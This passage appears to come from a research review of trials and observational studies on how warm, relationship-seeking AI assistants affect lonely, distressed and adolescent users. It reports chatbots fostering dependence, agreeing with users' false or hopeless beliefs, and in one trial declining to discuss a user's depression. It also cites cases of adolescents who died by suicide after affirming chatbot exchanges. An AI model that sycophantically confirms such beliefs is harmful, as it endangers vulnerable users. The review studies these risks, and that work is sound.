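Correction also led to much better performance, but it did not have to be blunt. The example corrective reply in *Invisible Saboteurs* calls the student's suggestion a great idea before addressing the misconceptions. The experiment therefore gives no reason to be harsh with novices, and it does not show whether experts perform better with bluntness.

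A trial that randomised all four kinds of reply could separate these effects. It would test participants' domain knowledge beforehand, then measure their satisfaction, their performance with the assistant, and their performance without it later. It should also run for several sessions, because encouragement could help novices by keeping them asking questions after they have been told they are wrong, and a 15-minute task would miss this.

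## Lonely users in long trials of warm assistants

Loneliness usually changes slowly, so researchers have to follow lonely people for weeks to learn how a warm assistant affects them. The two rival hypotheses are that the assistant gives lonely people support they lack, because it replies kindly and at any hour, and that it displaces human contact and makes them dependent on it.

The two expectations imply different outcomes depending on baseline loneliness, which is measured before anyone uses the assistant. If missing support matters most, the loneliest people should gain the most, since people with several close friends already have more support. If dependence matters most, the loneliest people should do worst, because they have the most reason to keep coming back. The invented trial fits the second pattern, since warmth leaves lonely users 7 points worse off and everyone else 3 points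 better off. The effect of displacement is harder to predict, because somebody who sees friends every evening has more contact to lose, but losing a single weekly visit could hurt a lonely person more.

Both could also be true on different timescales. An assistant might cheer a user up every evening and still leave her lonelier after a year.

To tell whether a warm assistant reduces loneliness, researchers have to compare lonely people who used one with equally lonely people who did something else, because lonely participants' scores tend to fall by the end of a trial anyway. *Beyond contextual stressors* cites a correlation of 0.73 between sittings for the UCLA scale. At that correlation, people who start 10 points above the mean will average only 7.3 points above it the second time, even if nobody treats them and the overall mean and spread stay the same.

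### Voice, text and time spent chatting

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Comparing the two voices comes closest to testing warmth, since comparing voice with text also changes the medium.

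In the October 2025 revision, the researchers found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The abstract of the first version, from March 2025, had reported that voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text chatbots, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users. It had also reported that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness.

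The change most likely comes from how the analysis treated time spent with the chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper to the trial, reports better wellbeing with voice after controlling for usage time. But participants chose how long to chat after they were assigned to a condition, so adjusting for usage can mislead, just as grouping users by their trust at the end of a trial can.

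Suppose, as an invented example, that voice has no effect on loneliness but leads people having a bad month to chat for longer. Light users of voice will then include fewer people having a bad month than light users of text. Voice will seem to protect light users from loneliness, and the protection will seem to disappear among heavy users, much like the pattern in the first abstract. Adjusting for loneliness measured at the start of the trial wouldn't remove this false impression, because the bad month came later.

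The first version also reported that participants were less lonely on average after the study. But everyone had used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have become less lonely without one.

The revised version still reports a link between voluntary use and worse outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever version they had. This is compatible with chatbots causing harm, but also with people chatting more because they were already struggling. The first version's analysis took starting scores into account, using a model that we can simplify to

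final loneliness = a + b × starting loneliness + c × daily use.

It might seem better to analyse the change in loneliness instead. But subtracting starting loneliness from both sides gives

change in loneliness = a + (b − 1) × starting loneliness + c × daily use,

which has the same c. Neither equation deals with someone who loses a job in the second week, becomes lonelier and chats more as a result. To find out whether longer use causes harm, researchers would have to randomise how much people use the chatbot.

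Participants in the trial used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who spend hours a day with a companion chatbot.

Some user characteristics were also associated with worse outcomes in exploratory analyses. In the revised version, people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially attracted to it were more emotionally dependent on it and had more problematic use. Trust and attraction can develop during use, so the chatbot's behaviour may have partly caused them. In the first version, a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached was also associated with greater loneliness.

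*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* reports that people who were lonelier at the start had worse outcomes. This doesn't show whether an engaging voice affects lonely people differently than it affects others.

### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking assistant

Kirk and colleagues varied the assistant's style more directly, by steering a model towards or away from relationship-seeking, which also changed its warmth. In their repeated-exposure study, 2,028 UK adults had 5–10 minute conversations every weekday for four weeks. In a separate single-exposure study, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later. In both studies, they also randomised the topic (either personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and whether the assistant could access earlier chats.

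The table compares users of relationship-seeking assistants with users of relationship-avoiding ones in the repeated-exposure study. The first five outcomes use 100-point scales, and the last two are in standard deviations (SD), with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| Separation distress (sadness when conversations end) | +6.04 points |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.34 points |
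| Reliance on the assistant | +2.71 points |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.47 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Emotional health combines depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, while social health combines loneliness and social connectedness. Relationship-seeking made people more attached to the assistant and keener on AI companionship, but had no discernible effect on either measure of health over the month.

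People's intention to seek companionship seems to rise only with repeated use. In the single-exposure study, the corresponding effect a month later was 1.29 points and not significant (p = 0.514).

Over the four weeks, separation distress, one sign of attachment, rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all versions of the assistant, and faster with more relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may be a normal reaction to the trial ending. Participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.70 points a week, and faster with more relationship-seeking assistants.

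Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural test because people may not report their feelings accurately. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the assistant, and 44% did. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who left without saying goodbye. This supports using the questionnaire to measure attachment. But participants also often said goodbye to the most relationship-avoiding assistant, and relationship-seeking assistants did not receive significantly more goodbyes on average.

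#### More relationship-seeking is not always more attractive

To see how the outcomes changed with the steering multiplier λ, Kirk and colleagues fitted curves of the form

outcome = b₀ + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³.

For separation distress and most other measures of attachment and appeal, b₁ was positive and b₂ and b₃ were negative. Near λ = 0, the linear term dominates, so more relationship-seeking raises the outcome. As λ approaches 1, the squared and cubed terms grow faster and lower the outcome again. Of the strengths tested, λ = 0.5 produced the most engagement, attachment and desire for future companionship. Participants liked the strongest version less, perhaps because its displays of emotion and claims of lived experience put them off.

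A trial that compared only the most relationship-seeking version with a neutral one could underestimate how much attachment a milder version would create. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their assistant at λ = 0.28, between the neutral version and the most attractive one. That estimate depends on an automated grader's scores.

The curves average over all users, but the strength people like best may vary. Lonely people might tolerate stronger displays of affection, so their attachment might still rise at a strength that puts others off. To test this, researchers would have to fit the curve separately at different levels of baseline loneliness.

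#### The dependency profile

Kirk and colleagues identified four groups of participants. Liking and distress at parting both rose in 45.2% of participants and both fell in 18.1%, while 13.8% came to like the assistant more without becoming more distressed. The remaining 23.0% came to want the assistant more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers call signals of dependency formation.

Relationship-seeking raised the odds of this dependency profile by a factor of 1.28. That corresponds to roughly 25% of people with relationship-seeking assistants showing the profile, compared with 21% of people with relationship-avoiding ones. The difference is a little over 4 percentage points, or one additional person for every 23. It rose to one additional person for every 11 when relationship-seeking assistants that discussed emotional topics were compared with relationship-avoiding assistants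 that discussed politics.

The evidence for the figure of one in 23 is not very strong. Its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which looked only for an increase, and would be about 0.05 in a two-sided test. The profile is also based on the direction of change and is not a diagnosis of dependence, so it can include someone whose distress rose only slightly from a very low level.

#### Could the average hide harm to lonely people?

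The main health results are averages over a census-representative sample, rather than separate effects for lonely and less lonely people. They are therefore compatible with a pattern like the one in the invented trial, where a loss of 0.35 SD among the loneliest fifth and a gain of 0.15 SD among everyone else give +1 an average effect of 0.05 SD. That average lies inside the interval for social health and at the upper limit of the interval for emotional health.

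Participants completed the 8-question UCLA loneliness scale before the trial, so researchers could use the data to test for such a pattern. If a fifth of the sample counted as lonely and their scores varied about as much as other people's, the margin of error for their social health would be about 0.06 × √5, or 0.13 SD. A loss of 0.35 SD would be detectable, but a loss of 0.1 SD could easily go unnoticed.

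People assigned to emotional conversations finished with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people assigned to political ones. Comparison with the single-exposure study suggests that the emotional conversations failed to improve emotional health rather than directly harming it. People who had talked about politics for a month ended in better emotional health than people who had talked to the assistant once, while those who had talked about emotions ended in about the same emotional health. However, Kirk and colleagues did not randomise people between the two studies, so other differences between the samples could explain this result.

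### Trials of access to a chatbot

Other trials gave some people a chatbot and other people something else to do. They can show whether having a warm chatbot is better than not having one, but not whether its warmth causes any difference.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. Participants filled in surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21, including the 20-question UCLA loneliness scale and an 18-question scale of social health. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on social health or relationships.

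A trial of this size could miss a moderate effect. With about half the participants in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 SD, or 8 points on the invented trial's wellbeing scale. Adjusting for starting scores would let them detect somewhat smaller differences, but separate estimates for lonely people would be much less precise.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who had a stronger desire for company at the start tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, and that people who saw it that way reported a greater impact on their social lives. They propose that wanting connection leads people to anthropomorphise the chatbot (attribute human qualities to it), which increases its effect on their relationships. But they did not randomise how human-like the chatbot seemed, so people who anthropomorphise chatbots may differ from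 others in ways that also affect their answers.

"Greater impact" doesn't necessarily mean harm, because of how the researchers calculated it. Participants rated the effect on their social interactions and on their relationships from harmful to helpful, with 4 as the neutral point. The measure of magnitude uses the distance from 4, ignoring direction:

magnitude = (|x₁ − 4| + |x₂ − 4|) / 2.

Someone who answers 2 to both questions, on the harmful side, gets the same magnitude as someone who answers 6 to both, on the helpful side, so the link with magnitude fits either of the rival expectations. Guingrich and Graziano also calculated a directional score, which distinguishes benefit from harm. Both scores depend on participants' own judgement of how the chatbot had affected their relationships.

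The researchers distinguish loneliness from the desire for company, which is useful for choosing a moderator. They point out that chronically lonely people may distrust others and be less motivated to seek contact. Two people with the same UCLA score could therefore respond differently to a warm assistant if one badly wants someone to talk to and the other has given up on company. The preregistered plan included tests of whether lonelier people anthropomorphise the chatbot more and whether vulnerable people report more social impact. These tests measure responses to Replika, so they don't show whether a less warm chatbot would suit lonely people better.

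#### A chatbot, a stranger or a journal

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) included human contact as one of its conditions. For two weeks, first-year students exchanged daily texts with a randomly chosen fellow student or a chatbot called Sam, or wrote a journal entry. According to a University of British Columbia news article, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the sample was 296 students in their first semester, and the journal entries were one sentence long.

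Only the students who texted another person reported lower loneliness afterwards. Chatting with Sam was no more effective than keeping the journal. A cold or unhelpful chatbot is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers had instructed Sam to listen actively, validate feelings and express care. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that students exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day with Sam or their human partner, so the number of messages doesn't explain the difference either.

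This result counts against the idea that a supportive chatbot can supply what lonely people lack, at least for new students over two weeks. It doesn't show that chatting with the bot replaces human contact. UBC reports that Sam eased negative mood and that the study found no evidence of harm. A student who chats with Sam instead of texting a classmate may miss a chance to become less lonely, but she may lose little if she would otherwise have done nothing.

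All the chatbot users talked to the same warm chatbot, Sam, so the trial did not vary warmth. The main result also averages over students with different levels of loneliness, and more isolated people might respond differently. A new student can text one of hundreds of potential friends nearby and perhaps arrange to meet, but a housebound person may have no such alternative to a chatbot.

#### The largest experiment

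An experiment from the economics research network CESifo followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that talking to a chatbot may make people feel better about the conversation but leave them lonelier. This finding points more clearly towards harm than those of the other trials, and the sample is much larger.

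A trial with 12,000 people split evenly between two groups has a good chance of detecting a difference of only 0.05 SD, or 1 point on the invented trial's scale, so a statistically significant increase in loneliness could be too small for most people to notice. But a small average increase could also come from a large effect on a few people. If 20% of the participants were lonely, there would be 2,400 of them, enough to compare effects by baseline loneliness much more precisely than the smaller trials can.

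The finding Osmonbekov describes is about talking to a chatbot, not about whether the chatbot is warm or neutral. If the harm comes from the time people spend with the chatbot, making it less warm might not remove the harm.

#### A few hours of conversation

The trials by Fang, Kirk, and Guingrich and their colleagues ran over many days, but participants chatted for only a few hours in total. The average was about two and a half hours in Fang and colleagues' trial. Conversations in Kirk and colleagues' trial totalled about two to three and a half hours, and the daily minimum in Guingrich and colleagues' Replika trial adds up to three and a half hours.

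A few minutes of conversation a day can hardly displace much human contact, so the absence of harm in these trials is weak evidence against displacement among people who talk to a companion every evening. The trials are stronger evidence against the claim that a few minutes of warm conversation a day will noticeably relieve loneliness within a month.

### People who choose their own chatbots

Observational studies can follow heavier and longer use, but without randomisation they are more open to confounding. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, OpenAI surveyed over 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode for three months, in addition to the trial with Fang and colleagues.

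Most sampled users had fairly neutral or practical conversations. But a small group of very heavy users often showed signs of emotional involvement, which a platform-wide average would hide.

The platform data are useful for finding such people, but they can't show that the chatbot's style made them heavy users, because OpenAI did not randomise warmth or access in this part of the research. Intensity of use is also a poor substitute for a loneliness score, since some people use voice mode all day for work and some lonely people hardly use it.

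*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Measuring the same people repeatedly lets researchers test whether loneliness predicts later use of chatbots for companionship and whether such use predicts later loneliness. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that both may be true.

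If so, loneliness could be both a cause and an effect of chatbot use. A person could turn to a chatbot because she is lonely, become a little lonelier as a result, and then use it more. A four-week trial would cover only the beginning of this process.

The order of events makes reverse causation less likely, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. Someone who moves to a new city may start talking to a chatbot in the first month and become lonelier over the next six because the move went badly. The study also looks at companionship use in general, regardless of the chatbot's style. To find out whether warmth contributes to the cycle, researchers would need to randomly assign people who already use chatbots for company to warm or neutral versions, measure their loneliness beforehand, and follow them for much longer than a month.

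## Distressed users and adolescents

Emotional distress, like loneliness, could change how a warm assistant affects someone. But distress covers several conditions, and a reply that suits one may be wrong for another.

### Kinds of distress

*Passing sadness* is a low mood after an argument or a bad day, and it usually lifts within hours or days. *Depression and anxiety* last longer and interfere with daily life. In a *suicidal crisis*, a person is thinking about ending their life and may act soon, so the most urgent question is whether they reach help in time. *Psychosis* involves losing touch with reality, for example through delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. *Mania* brings abnormally high energy, little sleep and often inflated confidence. These states can overlap. For example, a depressed person may be in a suicidal crisis, and a manic person may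 have delusions.

General trials include very few people in the most dangerous states. If one user in 1,000 were in a suicidal crisis (an invented rate), a trial of 2,000 people would include about two. Even a severe effect on such users would barely change the average result.

### Why one reply can calm or harm

Suppose a user writes, "Everyone went quiet when I walked into the kitchen at work. They'd been talking about me." A warm and agreeable assistant replies, "That's horrible. You don't deserve to be treated like that." (Both messages are invented.)

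A user who has just had a bad day may need only sympathy, and the next day she may not care whether her colleagues were talking about her. A depressed user might take the reply as more proof that nobody likes him. Someone developing a paranoid delusion might take it as confirmation of a plot. A user in a suicidal crisis would get sympathy but would not be asked whether he is safe.

Agreeing repeatedly could do more damage than agreeing once. The assistant wasn't in the kitchen, so its agreement is no evidence of what happened there. But if the user starts out 50% sure that she is right and treats each agreeing reply as evidence that triples the odds, she will be 75% sure after one reply, 90% after two and 96% after three, although the assistant has only repeated her own account.

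The harm in this example comes more from agreement than from warmth. A reply such as "That sounds upsetting. Could they have been talking about something else?" is also warm, but it doesn't confirm her belief.

Researchers have tested some of these mechanisms, though rarely in people who are unwell:

| Proposed mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Warm models agree more with a sad user's false beliefs | Tested on models, using sad sentences added to benchmark questions |
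| Agreement makes people surer that they are right | Tested on adults in general, using personal conflicts |
| Sympathetic replies reduce anxiety and depression | Tested in a small trial that changed other things too |
| Agreement strengthens a delusion | Plausible, but not tested by the trials below |
| Comfort without a safety question delays help in a crisis | Plausible, but not tested by the trials below |

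### Which style adolescents prefer

Adolescents may be especially responsive to a chatbot that sounds like a friend, because they are sensitive to peer rejection and have less experience judging what a machine can feel. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, recruited 284 U.S. parent-adolescent pairs online. The adolescents were 11 to 15 years old, and 94% had used an AI chatbot. Parents reported that 33% of the adolescents had received a mental health diagnosis at some point, including 17% with anxiety and 9% with depression.

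Everyone read two conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a school project. GPT-4.5 wrote both conversations, which were 175 and 179 words long. The relational chatbot spoke in the first person, said it cared and promised to always be there. The transparent chatbot was kind but more informational, and pointed out that AI doesn't experience feelings. Both encouraged the student to talk to the group.

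Participants then chose the chatbot they would prefer, with parents choosing for their child:

| Preferred style | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot, including 27 adolescents who wanted neither. If we count every adolescent, the share who chose the relational style falls to about 60%.

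On five-point scales, adolescents rated the relational chatbot as more emotionally close than the transparent one (3.62 against 2.83), more human-like (4.03 against 3.30) and more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64). Its average helpfulness rating was also higher (4.29 against 3.88), but not significantly (p = 0.082), and Kim, Xie and Yang conclude that the two styles seemed similarly helpful. However, the gap in helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust, which was significant, so the study is weak evidence that transparency doesn't make a chatbot seem less helpful.

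The researchers also compared adolescents who preferred different styles. The scores below come from standard questionnaires on which the reference population averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Parents rated family relationships, and adolescents rated their own stress and anxiety.

| Adjusted mean score | Preferred relational | Preferred transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of family relationships | 46.6 | 51.9 |
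| Stress | 55.8 | 51.6 |
| Anxiety | 51.3 | 44.9 |

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot also had poorer relationships with their peers than those who liked both styles equally. Depression did not differ significantly between the groups, and no differences in social isolation between pairs of groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Adolescents who preferred the relational style were about as anxious as the reference population, while those who preferred the transparent style were unusually calm, so the difference in anxiety is less alarming than it sounds. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent style, so that group's averages are imprecise. The difference in stress also weakened when the researchers adjusted for adolescents' AI use or diagnoses.

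#### Attraction and harm

This study shows who is attracted to a style but doesn't test whether the style harms them. An anxious adolescent may prefer the relational chatbot because it would help her, or prefer it even though it would make her withdraw from her friends. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because nobody in it used either chatbot. Its results therefore don't show that the relational style causes distress or that distressed adolescents should avoid it.

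When a product lets users choose a personality, stressed adolescents may choose the relational style more often. If they do, users of that style will report more stress than other users even if the style has no effect. A developer would have to assign styles at random to find out whether the relational style contributes to their stress.

The two conversations differed in content as well as style. The transparent chatbot suggested that groups sometimes overlook good ideas unintentionally, while the relational one offered no such explanation. This difference resembles Cheng and colleagues' finding that sycophantic replies are less likely to consider the other person's perspective. Some adolescents may have preferred the relational chatbot because it took the student's side.

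### Companion users' posts before and after

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied people who had chosen to use a companion chatbot. They identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika", and collected their posts and comments from the year before and the year after their first post or comment in a Replika forum. They compared these users with three groups: people who posted in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted in forums about voice assistants, and people who had not posted about AI assistants.

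The researchers first used each person's earlier posts to estimate a propensity score, the probability that someone who wrote such posts would be in the Replika group. They based the score on how often people posted, their vocabulary, and signs of depression, anxiety, stress, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. They then compared people with similar scores. This matching reduced the largest difference between the groups on these characteristics from 0.42 to 0.23 standard deviations, just inside the usual limit of 0.25. It also left only 1,984 Replika users, because the others had too few comparable people.

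The second step was a difference-in-differences analysis, which in its simplest form calculates

(R₁ − R₀) − (C₁ − C₀),

where R is the average for Replika users, C the average for the comparison group, and 0 and 1 mark the years before and after. In an invented example, if the share of posts expressing loneliness rose from 2% to 4% among Replika users and from 2% to 3% in the comparison group, the estimate would be 1 percentage point. Subtracting the first year removes lasting differences between the groups, and subtracting the comparison group's change removes trends that affect everyone.

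The main estimates were as follows. They are most naturally read as percentage points, and all are statistically significant except the one marked.

| Change in language among Replika users | Against chatbot users | Against voice-assistant users | Against people who posted about neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
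| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |
| Interpersonal focus | +0.48 | +0.74 | +0.76 |

Yuan and colleagues call the effects mixed because they see possible benefits in the increase in interpersonal language and the changes in how people expressed grief. It is hard to know whether these changes in writing mean that people feel better. The increases in language of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts are more worrying, and they appear relative to all three comparison groups.

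The size of the increase depends on the scale. In a separate comparison within the matched groups, language about suicidal thoughts was 28% to 52% higher among Replika users, whereas the estimates in the table are around one point. The direction was less consistent for anxiety. In the same comparison, anxious language was 20% lower among Replika users than among voice-assistant users.

#### The selection that may remain

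Matching and subtraction can't remove the effect of an event that happens around the time of the first Replika post. For example, someone whose partner dies may turn to Replika and also write more about loneliness. Matching wouldn't help because their earlier posts would look like those of someone whose partner was not about to die. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that such events may have influenced their results.

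The starting date is another problem because it marks a person's first post in a Replika forum, which may come months after they began using the app. The year "before" could therefore include some use, and the post itself could be a response to a bad experience. People who join a forum where others discuss loneliness may also write about it more without becoming lonelier. The study's software classified posts by their wording and did not diagnose anyone.

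Even if Replika caused the changes, the study couldn't attribute them to warmth, because Replika differs from ChatGPT and Alexa in many other ways, including its marketing, its memory and the romantic roles it offers.

### Trials in people with symptoms

Randomised trials control better for bereavement and other outside events, and several have tested chatbots designed to provide therapy. The summary *randomized trial of a generative ai chatbot for mental health treatment*, from C4TBH, a centre for technology and behavioural health, describes a trial of Therabot. Researchers assigned 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety, or a high risk of eating disorders to Therabot or a waiting list. Symptoms fell more with Therabot in all three groups, after four weeks of treatment and at eight weeks.

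Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average 51% reduction in symptoms for people with depression. That figure is a change over time, so it includes any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot, Therabot. The article reports a sample of 106 people, presumably those who received Therabot.

Staff also supervised Therabot. They intervened 15 times because of safety concerns such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times, according to C4TBH. The results may not apply to an unsupervised assistant.

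Therapy chatbots help less consistently with anxiety than with depression. The meta-analysis *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a moderate reduction in depression across ten studies (0.40 standard deviations) but almost no effect on anxiety across eight (0.03). Whether an assistant appears to help distressed users could therefore depend on whether researchers measure depression or anxiety.

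Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used a therapy chatbot. By ten weeks, average depression scores had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety scores by 0.79. The researchers classified 57.2% of participants as non-responding, so the average reduction came mostly from a minority. The study had no control group, so we can't tell whether the chatbot helped some people more than others or whether some would have recovered anyway.

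#### Comparisons between chatbots

Two trials compared chatbots with each other, but neither isolated tone:

- Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to a structured therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. Both chatbots reduced depression scores by a little under half a standard deviation compared with no chatbot, and did not differ significantly from each other. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference. It also excluded people in psychiatric treatment, so it says little about severe illness.
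- *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* compared two versions of Woebot, a self-help chatbot, in 160 people over two weeks. One version used generative AI and the other followed rules. The aim was to isolate the technology, and Woebot was meant to be friendly in both.

Another trial did randomise something close to tone. Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, assigned 60 Afghan women to ordinary GPT-4, GPT-4 instructed to be a supportive listener, or a waiting list. Women in the chatbot groups had a single one-hour conversation in January 2024. The outcome was the score on a 14-question anxiety and depression scale from 0 to 42, where higher is worse.

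| Mean score | Before | A week after the chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive listener | 19.65 | 17.05 | −2.60 |
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 17.35 | 20.50 | +3.15 |
| Waiting list | 18.55 | 20.20 | +1.65 |

The improvement with the supportive listener and the deterioration with ordinary GPT-4 were both statistically significant. Sahab and colleagues suggest that a lack of empathy may explain the deterioration, but the waiting list also got worse, so the chatbot may not have caused much of it. The supportive-listener group also started with the highest scores and the GPT-4 group with the lowest, and extreme averages tend to move back towards the middle. The two chatbots differ by 5.75 points if we compare changes in score, but by 3.45 if we compare only the final scores.

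Women rated the supportive listener higher for comfort and encouragement, but no higher for understanding them. Besides warmth, its instructions required it to use simple language, avoid pushy questions, and respect women's choices without comment, even if those choices seemed unwise. The last instruction is a form of deference, so the trial varied warmth and deference together.

Ordinary GPT-4 was also a poor neutral control. In the paper's example, a woman says she feels depressed, and GPT-4 replies that it can't provide the help she needs and that she should talk to someone else. The supportive listener expresses sympathy, recommends a professional and offers to keep talking. The trial therefore partly compares discussing the user's problem with declining to discuss it. An assistant that discussed the problem in a plain tone might have done as well as the supportive listener.

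Women also did not have to be very unwell to join the trial. They could enter with a WHO-5 wellbeing score of up to 19 out of 25 (76 on the 100-point version), and WHO suggests further assessment for scores below 50. The results are encouraging for supportive conversation with women who have few other sources of help, but they can't show that warmth is safe in a crisis or during psychosis.

### The case for and against warmth in distress

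Supporters of warm assistants argue that distressed people will say more to a kind assistant, stay in contact with it, and accept its suggestion to see a professional. The evidence differs for each claim.

*Disclosure.* Several of the 18 companion users Yuan and colleagues interviewed said they opened up because the chatbot was always available and didn't judge them. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking AI made people slightly more comfortable sharing personal information. But Sahab and colleagues found no significant difference in emotional language between women who talked to the supportive listener and those who talked to ordinary GPT-4. With only 20 women in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference.

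Hull and colleagues found that people who formed a stronger working alliance with the chatbot early on had better outcomes. Working alliance is a sense of trust and shared purpose, which therapists also try to build. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that, among distressed university students, a stronger alliance was associated with more engagement and, indirectly, with improvement. That trial compared a chatbot with face-to-face group therapy and did not randomise alliance, so the association may arise partly because people who are already getting better find it easier to trust a chatbot and keep using it.

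*Accepting a referral.* Users may find it easier to accept a recommendation to see a professional if the assistant expresses sympathy first, especially where mental illness carries a stigma. Sahab and colleagues argue this for Afghan women, but did not measure whether anyone sought help. Tone can't make up for unsuitable advice. One user interviewed by Yuan and colleagues recalled a chatbot suggesting that he look for more people when he had nobody around him.

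Warmth may also encourage dependence and make an assistant more likely to agree with users when agreeing is harmful. Another interviewee said that Replika was enough for her and that she no longer saw the need for friends. She had tried to put human contact first, but kept ending up alone in bed, chatting with Replika. Her account shows how a chatbot could displace other people, but not how often this happens. Kirk and colleagues' trial provides stronger evidence that relationship-seeking AI increases attachment, although such AI had no discernible effect on average emotional or social health over one month.

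The most serious evidence comes from individual cases. Kim, Xie and Yang cite news reports of adolescents who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. They describe the chatbots' language in the transcripts as intimate and highly affirming, and note that the chatbots sometimes agreed with the user's negative thoughts. These cases can't establish how much the chatbot contributed or how common the problem is, but they are a strong reason to test for agreement with hopeless or dangerous beliefs separately from kindness, because the claimed benefits of warmth don't require that kind of agreement.

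User satisfaction and time spent talking are poor measures of success when someone is in a suicidal crisis. The user may leave after a cold reply, before the assistant can suggest help, or may talk for hours with a comforting assistant while no one else knows about the danger. A study of crisis replies should measure whether the user contacted a person who could help, and how soon.

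## Differences between cultures and languages

If an assistant affects users in two countries differently, the difference can have three sources. People may want different things from it, such as company in one country and quick answers in the other, and a developer could respond by offering a choice of styles. They may read the same wording differently, so that "I think you're overwatering them" sounds like real doubt in one language and ordinary politeness in another, and the developer could then change the wording. Or the model may behave differently, by hedging more or making more mistakes in one of the languages, which is a fault in the model.

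### A design that separates the sources

To compare readers of two languages, researchers need replies with the same content in both. One translator puts each reply into the second language, and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back. The researchers then compare the back-translation with the original and revise any reply whose meaning has shifted.

Back-translation catches changes in content better than changes in tone. German has a familiar word for "you" (*du*) and a formal one (*Sie*), and both translate back into English as "you". A warm reply could become stiff in German and still pass this check, so native speakers should also compare the warm and neutral versions of each reply in their own language.

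To compare the model's behaviour, researchers ask it the same questions in each language, keep its replies, and translate each set into the other language. Readers in both countries can then see both sets. In this invented example, the outcome is how often people accept a wrong answer:

| Invented data: wrong answers accepted | Replies written in language A | Replies written in language B |
|---|---|---|
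| Readers in country A | 50% | 40% |
| Readers in country B | 62% | 52% |

In ordinary use, people read replies written in their own language, so the rates would be 50% and 52%, and the countries would look almost the same. But the replies written in language B contain more hedges, which lowers acceptance by 10 points, while readers in country B accept 12 points more of whatever they read. If Y(B, a) is the acceptance rate when readers in country B see replies written in language A, then

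Y(B, b) − Y(A, a) = [Y(B, b) − Y(B, a)] + [Y(B, a) − Y(A, a)],

or 2 = −10 + 12. The first bracket is the part due to the model and the second is the part due to the readers.

Researchers should measure preferences separately, by asking participants which style they would like before the software assigns one at random. They can then check whether people who wanted warmth respond better to it.

### What people say they want

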